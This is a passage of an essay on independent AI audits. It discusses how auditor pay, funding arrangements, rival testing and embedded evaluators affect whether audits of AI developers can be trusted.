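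Desai (2026) argues in *Schellman CEO* that two companies could therefore keep the same promise with very different audits. One might hire experts to test everything, while the other pays a firm to check a few controls that the firm itself helped design. Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of conflicts of interest and reports that make clear what the auditor left out. She runs a company that sells accredited AI audits, so stricter requirements could bring her business, but she is right that the same promise allows such different audits.

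Pay can influence an auditor without any explicit threat. An audit firm that earned $4 million of its $10 million annual revenue from one developer could lose 40% of its revenue if a damaging report led that developer to go elsewhere. If developers instead paid into a common fund that assigned auditors to them, no single company could dismiss a critical auditor, but the developers could still put pressure on the fund as a group.

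Some evaluators, such as METR, are funded by donations instead. Elon Musk has suggested that competing developers test one another's models before release, according to Fladgate. OpenAI and Anthropic tried something like this in 2025 with models that were already public. Rivals have the skill and motivation to find faults, but they might also exaggerate what they find or learn something useful for their own products, which makes them a poor choice as the only testers.

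A well-paid and honest auditor can still miss a problem that the developer hides. Amodei wants evaluators to work inside the companies with access similar to an employee's. Unlike an outside tester who receives a finished model for two weeks, they could see how a model behaves during training, read internal incident reports and ask an engineer why a test was cancelled.

Embedded evaluators would also learn trade secrets and might grow friendly with the people they were supposed to watch. A company could protect its secrets with a confidentiality agreement, but a broad one might stop evaluators from warning anyone outside the company. Much would depend on whether evaluators could report a serious danger to a public authority without the company's permission, and on who could end their contracts afterwards.
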